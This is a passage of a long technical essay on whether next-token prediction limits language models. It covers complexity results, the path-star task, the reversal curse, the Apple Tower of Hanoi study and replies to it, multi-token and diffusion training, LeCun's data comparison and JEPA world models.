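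They then got the same result from networks with random parameters, using small trained networks to translate the symbols into suitable inputs and outputs. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but does not give it its computing power. They attribute models' failures on reasoning tasks to the prompt, not to an inherent limit.

The theorem does not support that conclusion. A 1980s home computer with unlimited storage would also be universal, but nobody would call it intelligent. Being able to run a given algorithm is different from being able to find one, and the prompt that makes a model solve a hard problem may have to contain the solution method. Simulating a million-gate circuit with Magen's neuron would also take on the order of a trillion steps. These results do refute the idea that generating tokens in sequence rules out some kinds of computation in principle,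 so the generation claim needs another basis.

### Text that is hard to write from left to right

A more stubborn limit comes from Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Consider texts that consist of a logic formula followed by values that make it true. For example, the formula might be

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄),

followed by 1101, which sets A₁, A₂ and A₄ to true and A₃ to false. Checking the complete text is easy, since one only has to substitute the values. Eleven of the 16 possible assignments satisfy this formula, and eight of them begin with 1. If all the valid answers are equally common in the data, the correct probability of 1 as the first answer token is therefore 8/11.

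For long formulas, this probability can be extremely hard to compute. Given any formula F, we can add a new first variable A and form "not A, or F". The new formula is always true when A is 0, but when A is 1 it is true only if the remaining values satisfy F. A valid answer can therefore begin with 1 exactly when F has a solution, so computing the right probability for that one token would determine whether F has a solution.

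This is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Lin and colleagues make the widely held but unproved assumption that no such method exists, even with a polynomial amount of precomputed information for each input length, such as trained parameters. Under that assumption, no amount of data or training computation would be enough, and the model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Approximating the probabilities would not avoid the limit, because the model would still have to distinguish zero from a positive number. Reasoning after the formula does not help in the worst case either, since polynomially many written steps are still a polynomial-time computation.

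Whether this is a weakness of autoregressive models depends on who supplies the formula. If a user supplies it, finding a solution is just as hard for any other efficient program. Lin and colleagues compare autoregressive models with energy-based models, which LeCun has long championed and which score complete texts. An energy-based model can easily recognize a correct solution, but it still has to search for one, which can take exponential time. An autoregressive model that proposes solutions for a verifier to check has much the same problem. People cannot solve every large formula either, so the result does not rule out human-level intelligence.

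The order of writing does matter if the program may write both the problem and the solution. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of texts that begin "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce such texts quickly by picking two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product before the factors. A model that writes the product without having chosen the factors must then factor it, which seems infeasible for very large numbers.

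The remedy is to plan before writing, as a crime novelist decides on the murderer before starting chapter one. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden steps remove the limit if they come before the visible text, but add nothing if they come after it. A chain of thought can serve as such a plan. But the probability of a finished text then becomes hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every plan that might have led to it.

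Lin and colleagues also tested energy-based models on ordinary text. Those trained from scratch predicted text less well than comparable autoregressive models, but using one to adjust an autoregressive model's scores improved prediction slightly on all three of their datasets.

### What training finds

Most of the results above show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Malach's and Magen's work is unusual in showing both, because their predictors are simple enough to be learned by provably efficient methods. The guarantees require training examples that show the complete chain of steps. Joshi and colleagues found that when a predictor reuses its weights, the number of examples it needs does not have to grow with the length of the chain.

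Learning from final answers alone is much harder. Magen and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do it in general, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. A learner that could recover any efficient program from examples of its inputs and outputs could break the codes built on these functions.

Much therefore depends on where the intermediate steps come from. Textbooks contain them for familiar problems, but nobody has written them down for unsolved ones, and Malach acknowledges that providing long chains is often impractical. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can avoid this problem, because the model writes its own chains and training reinforces those that reach a correct answer. But the model must sometimes succeed before it can learn this way. If it finds a working chain once in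 a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. The theorems don't guarantee that a model will get past this stage, even if next-token prediction teaches it no bad habits.

### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues studied problems that combine many small steps, including long multiplication. They proved that if a model has a fixed chance of error whenever it multiplies by a single digit, its chance of a wrong final answer approaches certainty as the numbers get longer, even if it does all the addition perfectly. This is a version of the argument about accumulating errors. They also found that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent calculations.

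The training data offer a better explanation for the trouble with multiplication than TC0 does, since multiplication is in TC0. Malach trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters on worked examples, and it learned to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a specialized Transformer with 7 billion parameters.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) attracted more attention. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least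 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

Shojaee and colleagues sampled 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard puzzles. Near the difficulty where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The team concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

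*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Its most damaging point concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple's scoring counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticized the use of unsolvable puzzles. This flaw invalidates those cases but does not affect the other three puzzles.

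Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks but not 13. Performance already fell sharply beyond about eight disks, though a nine-disk solution needs only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models stopped well short of the limit and suggests that they did so deliberately. In one replication, a model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some of the failures, but it does not show that the models could have finished.

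Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method, but they may have remembered it rather than worked it out, since the program is a standard textbook exercise.

MAKER, the voting system described earlier, is the most direct answer to Apple's study. It used an ordinary autoregressive model to solve the same puzzle with 20 disks. People supplied the strategy and divided the work into single moves, so the result shows that such a model can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but not that it can devise one.

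## Whether predicting the next token teaches the right thing

The chain rule can express any probability distribution over texts as a product of next-token probabilities, so if next-token prediction falls short, the reason must be what a network learns from it.

Developers have a strong reason to keep the left-to-right order, which Miranda (2026) explains in terms of computation in *Why Energy-Based Models?*. An autoregressive model's probabilities only have to add up to 1 over the token list at each position. With a list of 262,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, that means summing about 26 million terms. To turn its scores into probabilities, a model that scores whole texts would have to sum over 262,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with 542 digits.

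### A simple task that training fails to teach

In his argument about accumulating errors, LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and makes only occasional mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) looked for a task where teacher forcing never produces a good predictor.

They used a "path-star" graph, in which d arms leave a central node and never branch again. Here is an example with three arms:

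7 → 12 → 31 → 5

7 → 44 → 9 → 60

7 → 23 → 18 → 2

The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start (7) and a goal at the end of one arm (say 60). The model must write the path, which is 7, 44, 9, 60. This is easy to work out backwards, because only 9 leads to 60 and only 44 leads to 9. But under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts a node:

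| Path the model sees | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44 | Trace the path back from 60 |
| 7, 44 | 9 | Find the edge that starts at 44 |
| 7, 44, 9 | 60 | Find the edge that starts at 9 |

Every step after the first is a simple lookup that does not use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so it learns nothing more from them.

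The model now has only the first node left to learn, which is hard in isolation. It has to do several lookups internally, and one wrong lookup usually makes the answer wrong, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter if the network tended to use the same operation for every lookup.

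Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on up to 200,000 graphs: a small Transformer with no prior training, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about once in d attempts, no better than guessing an arm. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains that such models memorize the first node of each training example. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the right one.

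Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no amount of checking afterwards can get a correct plan out of such a model. This is too strong for a single path, because with five arms, a program that rejects paths ending at the wrong node would need five attempts on average. But if a task had ten such blind choices in a row and a check only at the end, the program would need almost ten million.

### What repairs it

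The simplest fix is to train the model to write the path from the goal back to the start. Each node has only one possible predecessor in that direction, and even models trained from scratch learn the task. These models still train by next-token prediction and generate one token at a time, so the failure comes from combining teacher forcing with an unhelpful token order. This is evidence against the generation claim. A chain of thought that traces the path backwards before answering should work for the same reason.

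Another repair is "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct path in the input with dummy tokens. The model has to predict every node from the graph alone, so the lookup no longer works. On some of the easier graphs, models trained this way solved new examples, and the researchers found that one model they tracked learned the last nodes first. On most graphs, however, the models could not fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent and reports that ordinary training fails on graphs with as few as two arms.

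The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some later studies generated new graphs for every batch, which makes the task easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000. The paper's method trains the model to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, an idea close to LeCun's JEPA. Its results on the fixed set are encouraging but inconclusive.

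Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they do not know whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They suspect the failure affects fiction, where a model trained on thousands of novels might learn to explain a plot twist that has already appeared but not to set one up.

### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to simple forms of creativity. The writer of a riddle such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" has to think of the punchline before writing the question.

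In their simplest task, the model is trained on groups of two "children" followed by their shared "parent", and has to produce new valid groups. If there are 100 parents with 50 children each, a model that chooses the parent first needs to learn only 5,000 parent-child links. But under teacher forcing, the parent is easy to infer from the two children that come before it. The model therefore never learns to choose the parent first, and has to learn the roughly 250,000 ordered pairs of children that belong together.

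Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Adding teacherless training to a 2-billion-parameter model raised this share almost fivefold on two of the four tasks. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples. In three of the tasks, no order of tokens is easier than another, so reversing the token order, which fixes the path-star task, would not help.

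These results show that models learn inefficiently from next-token prediction, whereas the path-star models did not learn the task at all. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. Teacherless training helped small Transformers little, and on real summarization tasks it made the output of larger ones only slightly more varied. Putting a random string before each training example also made the models' outputs more varied while keeping next-token prediction, but they still repeated training examples.

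### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned in training that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to name Bob's wife. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the term applies only where the reversed statement follows from the original. "Paris is a city" does not imply that any given city is Paris, so a model is right not to reverse it.

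The training objective offers a straightforward explanation, because the sentence about Alice trains the model to predict "Bob" after "Alice" but never "Alice" after "Bob". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods on four tests and found that models could answer reversed questions only when training had also made them predict the first-named person or thing. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions separately, so a model can pass the tests without having a unified fact.

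Next-token prediction does not make the reversal curse inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data, and a 1-billion-parameter model went from answering almost no reversed questions to half of them. The curse probably matters most for obscure facts, which the data may state only once. When the relevant document is in the prompt, the model can find the answer there.

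### A bias towards likely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that next-token training would bias models even on tasks that have nothing to do with probability. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding is mechanical, but GPT-4 was much more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence.

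| GPT-4's task | Accuracy in the likely or common case | Accuracy in the unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |

Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as those that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message about something not exactly planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

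A predictor that combines uncertain evidence with prior probability would behave this way. Suppose the model's rough decoding favours the right word over a more common one by 9 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text. The wrong word is then more than twice as probable as the right one. The same method works well for reading smudged handwriting. If the decoding were reliable, the evidence would outweigh the prior and the bias would disappear.

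*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) supports this explanation. Even when GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy on shift ciphers depended on how likely the answer was and how common the shift was. It also depended on how many places each letter had to move, as one would expect if each step added some risk of error.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It handled rare versions of most tasks nearly as well as common ones, scoring 99.9% when it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word. But the difference reappeared on harder tests, such as sorting lists in which every word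 began with "i", where the model was less accurate in reverse alphabetical order than in the usual order.

This seems to be the latest direct test, and o1-preview dates from September 2024, so it is unclear how much of the bias remains in the models of late 2026. The bias hardly matters for ciphers any more, because a model can write a short program that decodes unlikely messages as well as likely ones. It would do more harm where no program can check the answer, for example if a model dismissed a correct but unusual diagnosis.

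### A proof that next-token prediction can teach long-range structure

In December 2025, Cao and Vempala offered a theoretical defence of next-token prediction. They ask whether any checking program could tell a model's text from real text. The checker reads the opening of a real text and the k tokens that follow, then returns 1 if it detects a fault, such as bad grammar or a wrong sum, and 0 otherwise. The checker's advantage is how much more often, on average, it returns 1 for the model's continuations than for real ones.

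The theorem starts with a window of k tokens, a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and limits on the checker's size (ℓ) and running time. The procedure trains a model to the lowest next-token loss possible for its size, then does the same for a slightly larger model. It stops when the extra size no longer reduces the loss noticeably. With at least 90% probability, two sizes are enough, and no checker within the limits has an advantage greater than ε over the resulting model. The model's size is at most proportional to

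k²(ℓ + k) / ε⁴,

however long the documents are.

The proof uses the fact that a checker able to tell the model's text from real text can also improve the model. If the checker has advantage α, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags cuts the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). With a ten-token window (k = 10) and an advantage of 0.1, the cut is at least 0.00025. A slightly larger model could include this correction, so if its loss is not lower by that much, developers can conclude that no such checker exists without knowing what it would look for. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so only a finite number of such improvements are possible.

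The theorem depends on demanding conditions. It covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory, but not Transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, without establishing how much data that takes. The model's running time may grow exponentially with k. The guarantee covers only the k tokens after a real opening, so it may not hold once a model has written thousands of tokens of its own.

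The path-star failure is compatible with the theorem. A simple checker can detect that a path ends at the wrong node, so by the theorem a model with a lower loss must exist, but training did not find it. The theorem therefore supports minimizing next-token loss as a goal but does not show that ordinary training can achieve it. The theorem's standard is also the training text, so if the people who wrote that text made arithmetic mistakes, a model that matched it would make them just as often.

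### Planning a rhyme

Models' internal activity provides some evidence that next-token training teaches them to plan. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted the features for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

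*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and must also shape the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models more likely to write "a" where "an" was needed.

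Rhymes were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of couplets properly, and Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But after the switch, the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. Factors other than size also matter. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing internal features at the line break can redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

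*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between a rhyme that researchers can read from a model's internal state and one that the model uses. Replacing the rhyme changes the output only if the model uses it. The experiments on Haiku and Qwen-3 pass this stricter test, so next-token prediction evidently does not prevent planning. But both models had training beyond pretraining, so these results alone do not show which stage taught them to plan.

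Next-token prediction rewards some planning, since a model that anticipates "accountant" can better predict the "an" before it. The reward is weak, however, because teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" as context for the next word, even if the model would have written "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they train on their own output, as in reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

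### Rewarding whole answers

In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones. That change alone would probably not solve the path-star task. If the model has to answer immediately, the reward indicates only whether it chose the right arm, and teacher forcing already provides that information.

The benefit comes from letting the model write before it answers. With five arms, a model that guesses earns a reward one time in five, while one that first traces the path backwards can earn it every time. Training will therefore reinforce tracing once the model has tried it. This weakens the path-star result as an argument about current systems, but the result is still good evidence that next-token prediction alone can fail.

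Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that the same remedy works for originality. Reinforcement learning usually improves the quality of individual answers, and they question whether a model can efficiently search a huge space of ideas by writing out candidates. Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning, so they leave the question open.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction keeps the left-to-right order but trains the model to predict several future tokens at each position. In the graph above, a model that has seen only node 7 must now predict both 44 and 9. It cannot look up 9 from 44 because it has not yet seen 44.

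In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that multi-token prediction consistently beat next-token prediction at finding paths, logical satisfiability problems and the number puzzle Countdown. They also proved that training with multi-token prediction on a star graph teaches a simplified two-layer Transformer to look at the goal first and then trace the path backwards.

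Predicting several future tokens does not always work, even on small graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted up to four future tokens failed on a graph with five arms and a path length of five. A model trained to predict only the order of upcoming tokens solved every test example.

The gains from multi-token prediction also seem to depend on scale. According to *MemoSight* (2026), they appear mainly in large-scale pretraining, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that the method can harm models with around 300 million parameters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) adds that a model can score higher while relying on new shortcuts, giving right answers without having learned the rules of the environment it describes.

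### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models abandon the fixed order. The leading kind, masked diffusion, learns by filling in gaps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the procedure. For each text, training picks a fraction r between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability r, and has the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

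−(1 / rT) × (sum of ln p(hidden token | visible tokens) over all hidden tokens).

Dividing by r gives each hidden token more weight when few are hidden. The model sometimes has to predict "Alice" from "'s husband is Bob", which explains why masked diffusion reduces the reversal curse.

To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and usually fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence first. It considers all positions together, but the basic version cannot change a token once it is filled in, a limitation that critics also attribute to autoregressive models. Newer versions can hide tokens again and revise them. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports that this raised a quality score from 0.04 to 0.40 with 1,024 rounds of revision and to 0.66 with 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

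LLaDA, a well-known model, showed that masked diffusion works with billions of parameters, and its successor, LLaDA 2.0, reached 100 billion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models are now in commercial use. Their main attraction is speed. Open-weight diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy, and some commercial developers report up to ten times.

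Training a diffusion language model takes more computation than training an autoregressive one. A widely cited estimate put it at 16 times as much to reach the same loss. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this estimate by training about 1,700 models.

| Diffusion model | Training computation relative to an autoregressive model |
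|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, separate networks for reading and writing | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, separate networks | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, separate networks | 3.0 times |

The first reduction comes only from better measurement. The older method gives an upper bound on the loss, based on random token orders that the model never uses when generating text. The later reductions come from better designs, but most of these bring the model closer to autoregression. The model generates blocks from left to right, and with one-token blocks it would be autoregressive. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

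At equal computation, the autoregressive models also did best on average across eight standard benchmarks, at least at the three largest budgets. The models had at most about 2 billion parameters, so the ratios could differ for frontier models. The gap did hold in a test with three times the computation.

Diffusion looks better when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two other teams who found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes autoregression when both kinds of model train repeatedly on the same limited data. This is likely because masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, which gives the model new problems to solve, while next-token prediction repeats the same ones. If developers run out of good text before they run out of computation, training a diffusion model could be worthwhile even if it takes several times as much computation.

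## Whether text is enough to learn how the world works

Masked diffusion and multi-token prediction change how a model learns from text, but LeCun also objects to the text itself, because he thinks written language captures only a small, abstract part of what people know about the world. According to a Chinese news report from November 30, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He supports this with a calculation that also appears in his April lecture.

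### Counting a child's data

| | Language model | Four-year-old child |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text | 16,000 waking hours of vision |
| Conversion to bytes | 3 bytes per token | 2 million bytes per second |
| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

LeCun assumes that the child receives data through two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. He adds that a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read the model's training text. He concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model.

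LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but the two totals are too close to support his argument. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have received more data than the child, and LeCun would presumably not change his mind. His argument therefore has to depend on the kind of data each receives.

Bytes are also a poor measure of information. If a model predicts text with an average loss of 2 nats per token (an illustrative figure), each token contains only about 2.9 bits that the model could not predict, so the 30 trillion tokens contain about 11 terabytes of unpredictable information rather than 90. Vision is probably more redundant than text, because neighbouring nerve fibres carry almost the same signal and a room looks much as it did a second ago. LeCun's rate for vision is 16 megabits per second, while ordinary compressed high-definition video needs about 5.

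Estimates of how much data a child takes in depend heavily on where one measures. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, a child's first four years come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. The amount a child learns from is unknown, and neither figure measures it. Redundancy can also be useful for learning, because a model can only learn to predict one part of its data from another if the two are related.

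People who are blind from birth are a better test of whether the visual stream is necessary, because they become generally intelligent without any of those 115 terabytes. Counted LeCun's way, the roughly 60,000 fibres of the two auditory nerves would supply about 3% as much. But blind children also touch things, move around and find out what happens when they drop a cup, so they don't show that text is enough, and nobody has ever grown up on text alone. The comparison between children and language models also leaves out evolution, which gives a child's brain a great deal of structure before it receives any data, while a language model starts with random parameters.

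Developers now train models on images, sound and video as well as text, but LeCun argues that this does not help if the model still has to generate every detail. He says generative prediction works for text but "does not work for high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data". The remaining questions are whether a model that predicts sequences learns the process that produced them, and whether some other method learns the physical world better.

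### Do sequence models learn the rules behind their data?

The classic evidence that language models can learn how a world works from text comes from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so legality depends on the colours of discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly played games. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet 99.99% of its moves were legal.

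To test whether the model had only memorized sequences of moves, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The retrained model still played legally after that opening. They then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when it used the activity of an untrained model.

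A probe can find information that a model does not use, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can lead a network to build an internal model of something it was never given directly. Othello is an easy case, though, because the rules are exact, the board is tiny, and the model was trained on millions of games.

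Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Nearly every turn the models proposed was valid, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist and could not physically fit. When the researchers forced a model trained on shortest routes to make occasional detours, it failed to reach its destination about a third of the time. A model trained on random routes did much better, probably because those routes covered more of the city than the shortest ones.

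In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a Transformer on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new paths very accurately. They then gave it some further training to output the force on a planet. A model that had organized its knowledge around forces should have needed few examples and extended them correctly to new systems. Instead it predicted forces badly, and the formula that best described its answers was nonsense. Fitting the formula to a different sample of solar systems gave different nonsense.

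A model can predict orbits without finding Newton's law, just as Kepler could without knowing about forces. But a model that has learned only a good rule for orbits will be little help in predicting how an apple falls. Good predictions on familiar data therefore do not show that a model has learned the process behind it, which matters most when the model is used on problems unlike those it was trained on.

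Later work suggests that the model's design was partly responsible. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues returned to the planetary problem with three changes. The model predicted positions as continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens, and it trained on slightly noisy histories so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. With those two changes, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. The third change limited its input to the immediate past. It could then no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed an internal representation of the forces.

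This model was still a Transformer predicting the next step, so next-step prediction does not prevent a model from learning physics. But the first change, which replaced tokens with continuous values, gives LeCun's view some support. The researchers also knew in advance that a planet's motion depends only on its present state, so they could tell the model which parts of the past to ignore. No one will be able to do that for a model that has to discover new laws.

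### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative starts from a problem with predicting video. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A language model can represent this by giving "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.5 each, but there is no list of all possible video frames to assign probabilities to. A network trained to predict pixels by minimizing the average squared error does best by predicting the average of the two futures, which is a frame with two faint balls. This is why early video predictors produced blurry pictures. Generative models can avoid the blur by sampling one possible future, but they still have to generate every visual detail, such as each leaf and shadow.

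A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. It has two parts that learn together. An encoder, f, turns an observation into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor, g, takes the representation of the present observation x, along with an action a, and predicts the representation of the later observation y. Training reduces

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖² + λR.

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. R is a penalty explained below, and λ sets its weight.

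A video from a moving car might show leaves fluttering on a roadside tree. If the encoder records the motion of every leaf, the predictor cannot forecast it and the first term stays high. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the leaves and keep the position of the road, which the predictor can forecast from the steering. A model that generates pixels cannot drop the leaves, because they are part of the image it has to produce.

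If the encoder f returns the same numbers for every observation, the prediction is always perfect but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and LeCun describes two main ways to prevent it. In distillation, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target f(y), and training does not adjust that copy to make the target easier to predict. The other approach adds the penalty R, which rises when the representations carry too little information. SIGReg, for example, pushes the representations of different observations towards a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, and checks the fit by projecting them onto many random lines. A collapsed encoder puts every observation at the same point on each line, which is far from a bell curve.

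Preventing collapse still takes care. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report that 3 of 36 training runs collapsed abruptly at their usual setting of λ, and that runs also collapsed at every other setting they tried. Limiting the size of each parameter update prevented most of these collapses. None of their longer runs collapsed, and those runs also learned more slowly.

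A subtler weakness is that a JEPA keeps what is predictable, which may not be what matters. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal, LeCun and colleagues trained JEPAs on videos of a moving dot. When the background noise changed with every frame, the models ignored it and tracked the dot. When the noise stayed fixed, they tended to encode the noise instead, because an unchanging pattern is easy to predict.

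### Planning by trying out actions

A JEPA that predicts the results of actions can serve as the world model in a planner. In LeCun's design, planning works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a representation, and does the same for an image of the goal.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The predictor works out the state after the first action, then uses that as the starting point for the second, and so on.
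4. A cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Further costs can penalize unsafe states along the way.
5. The planner adjusts the actions to reduce the total cost, and repeats until it has a good sequence.
6. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The last step limits the damage from prediction errors, which would otherwise accumulate as they do in an autoregressive language model. LeCun also proposes planning at several levels of detail. Someone travelling from a New York office to Paris first decides to get to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to go down to the street, without working out every muscle movement in advance. A high-level model would predict further ahead in less detail and set subgoals for the level below.

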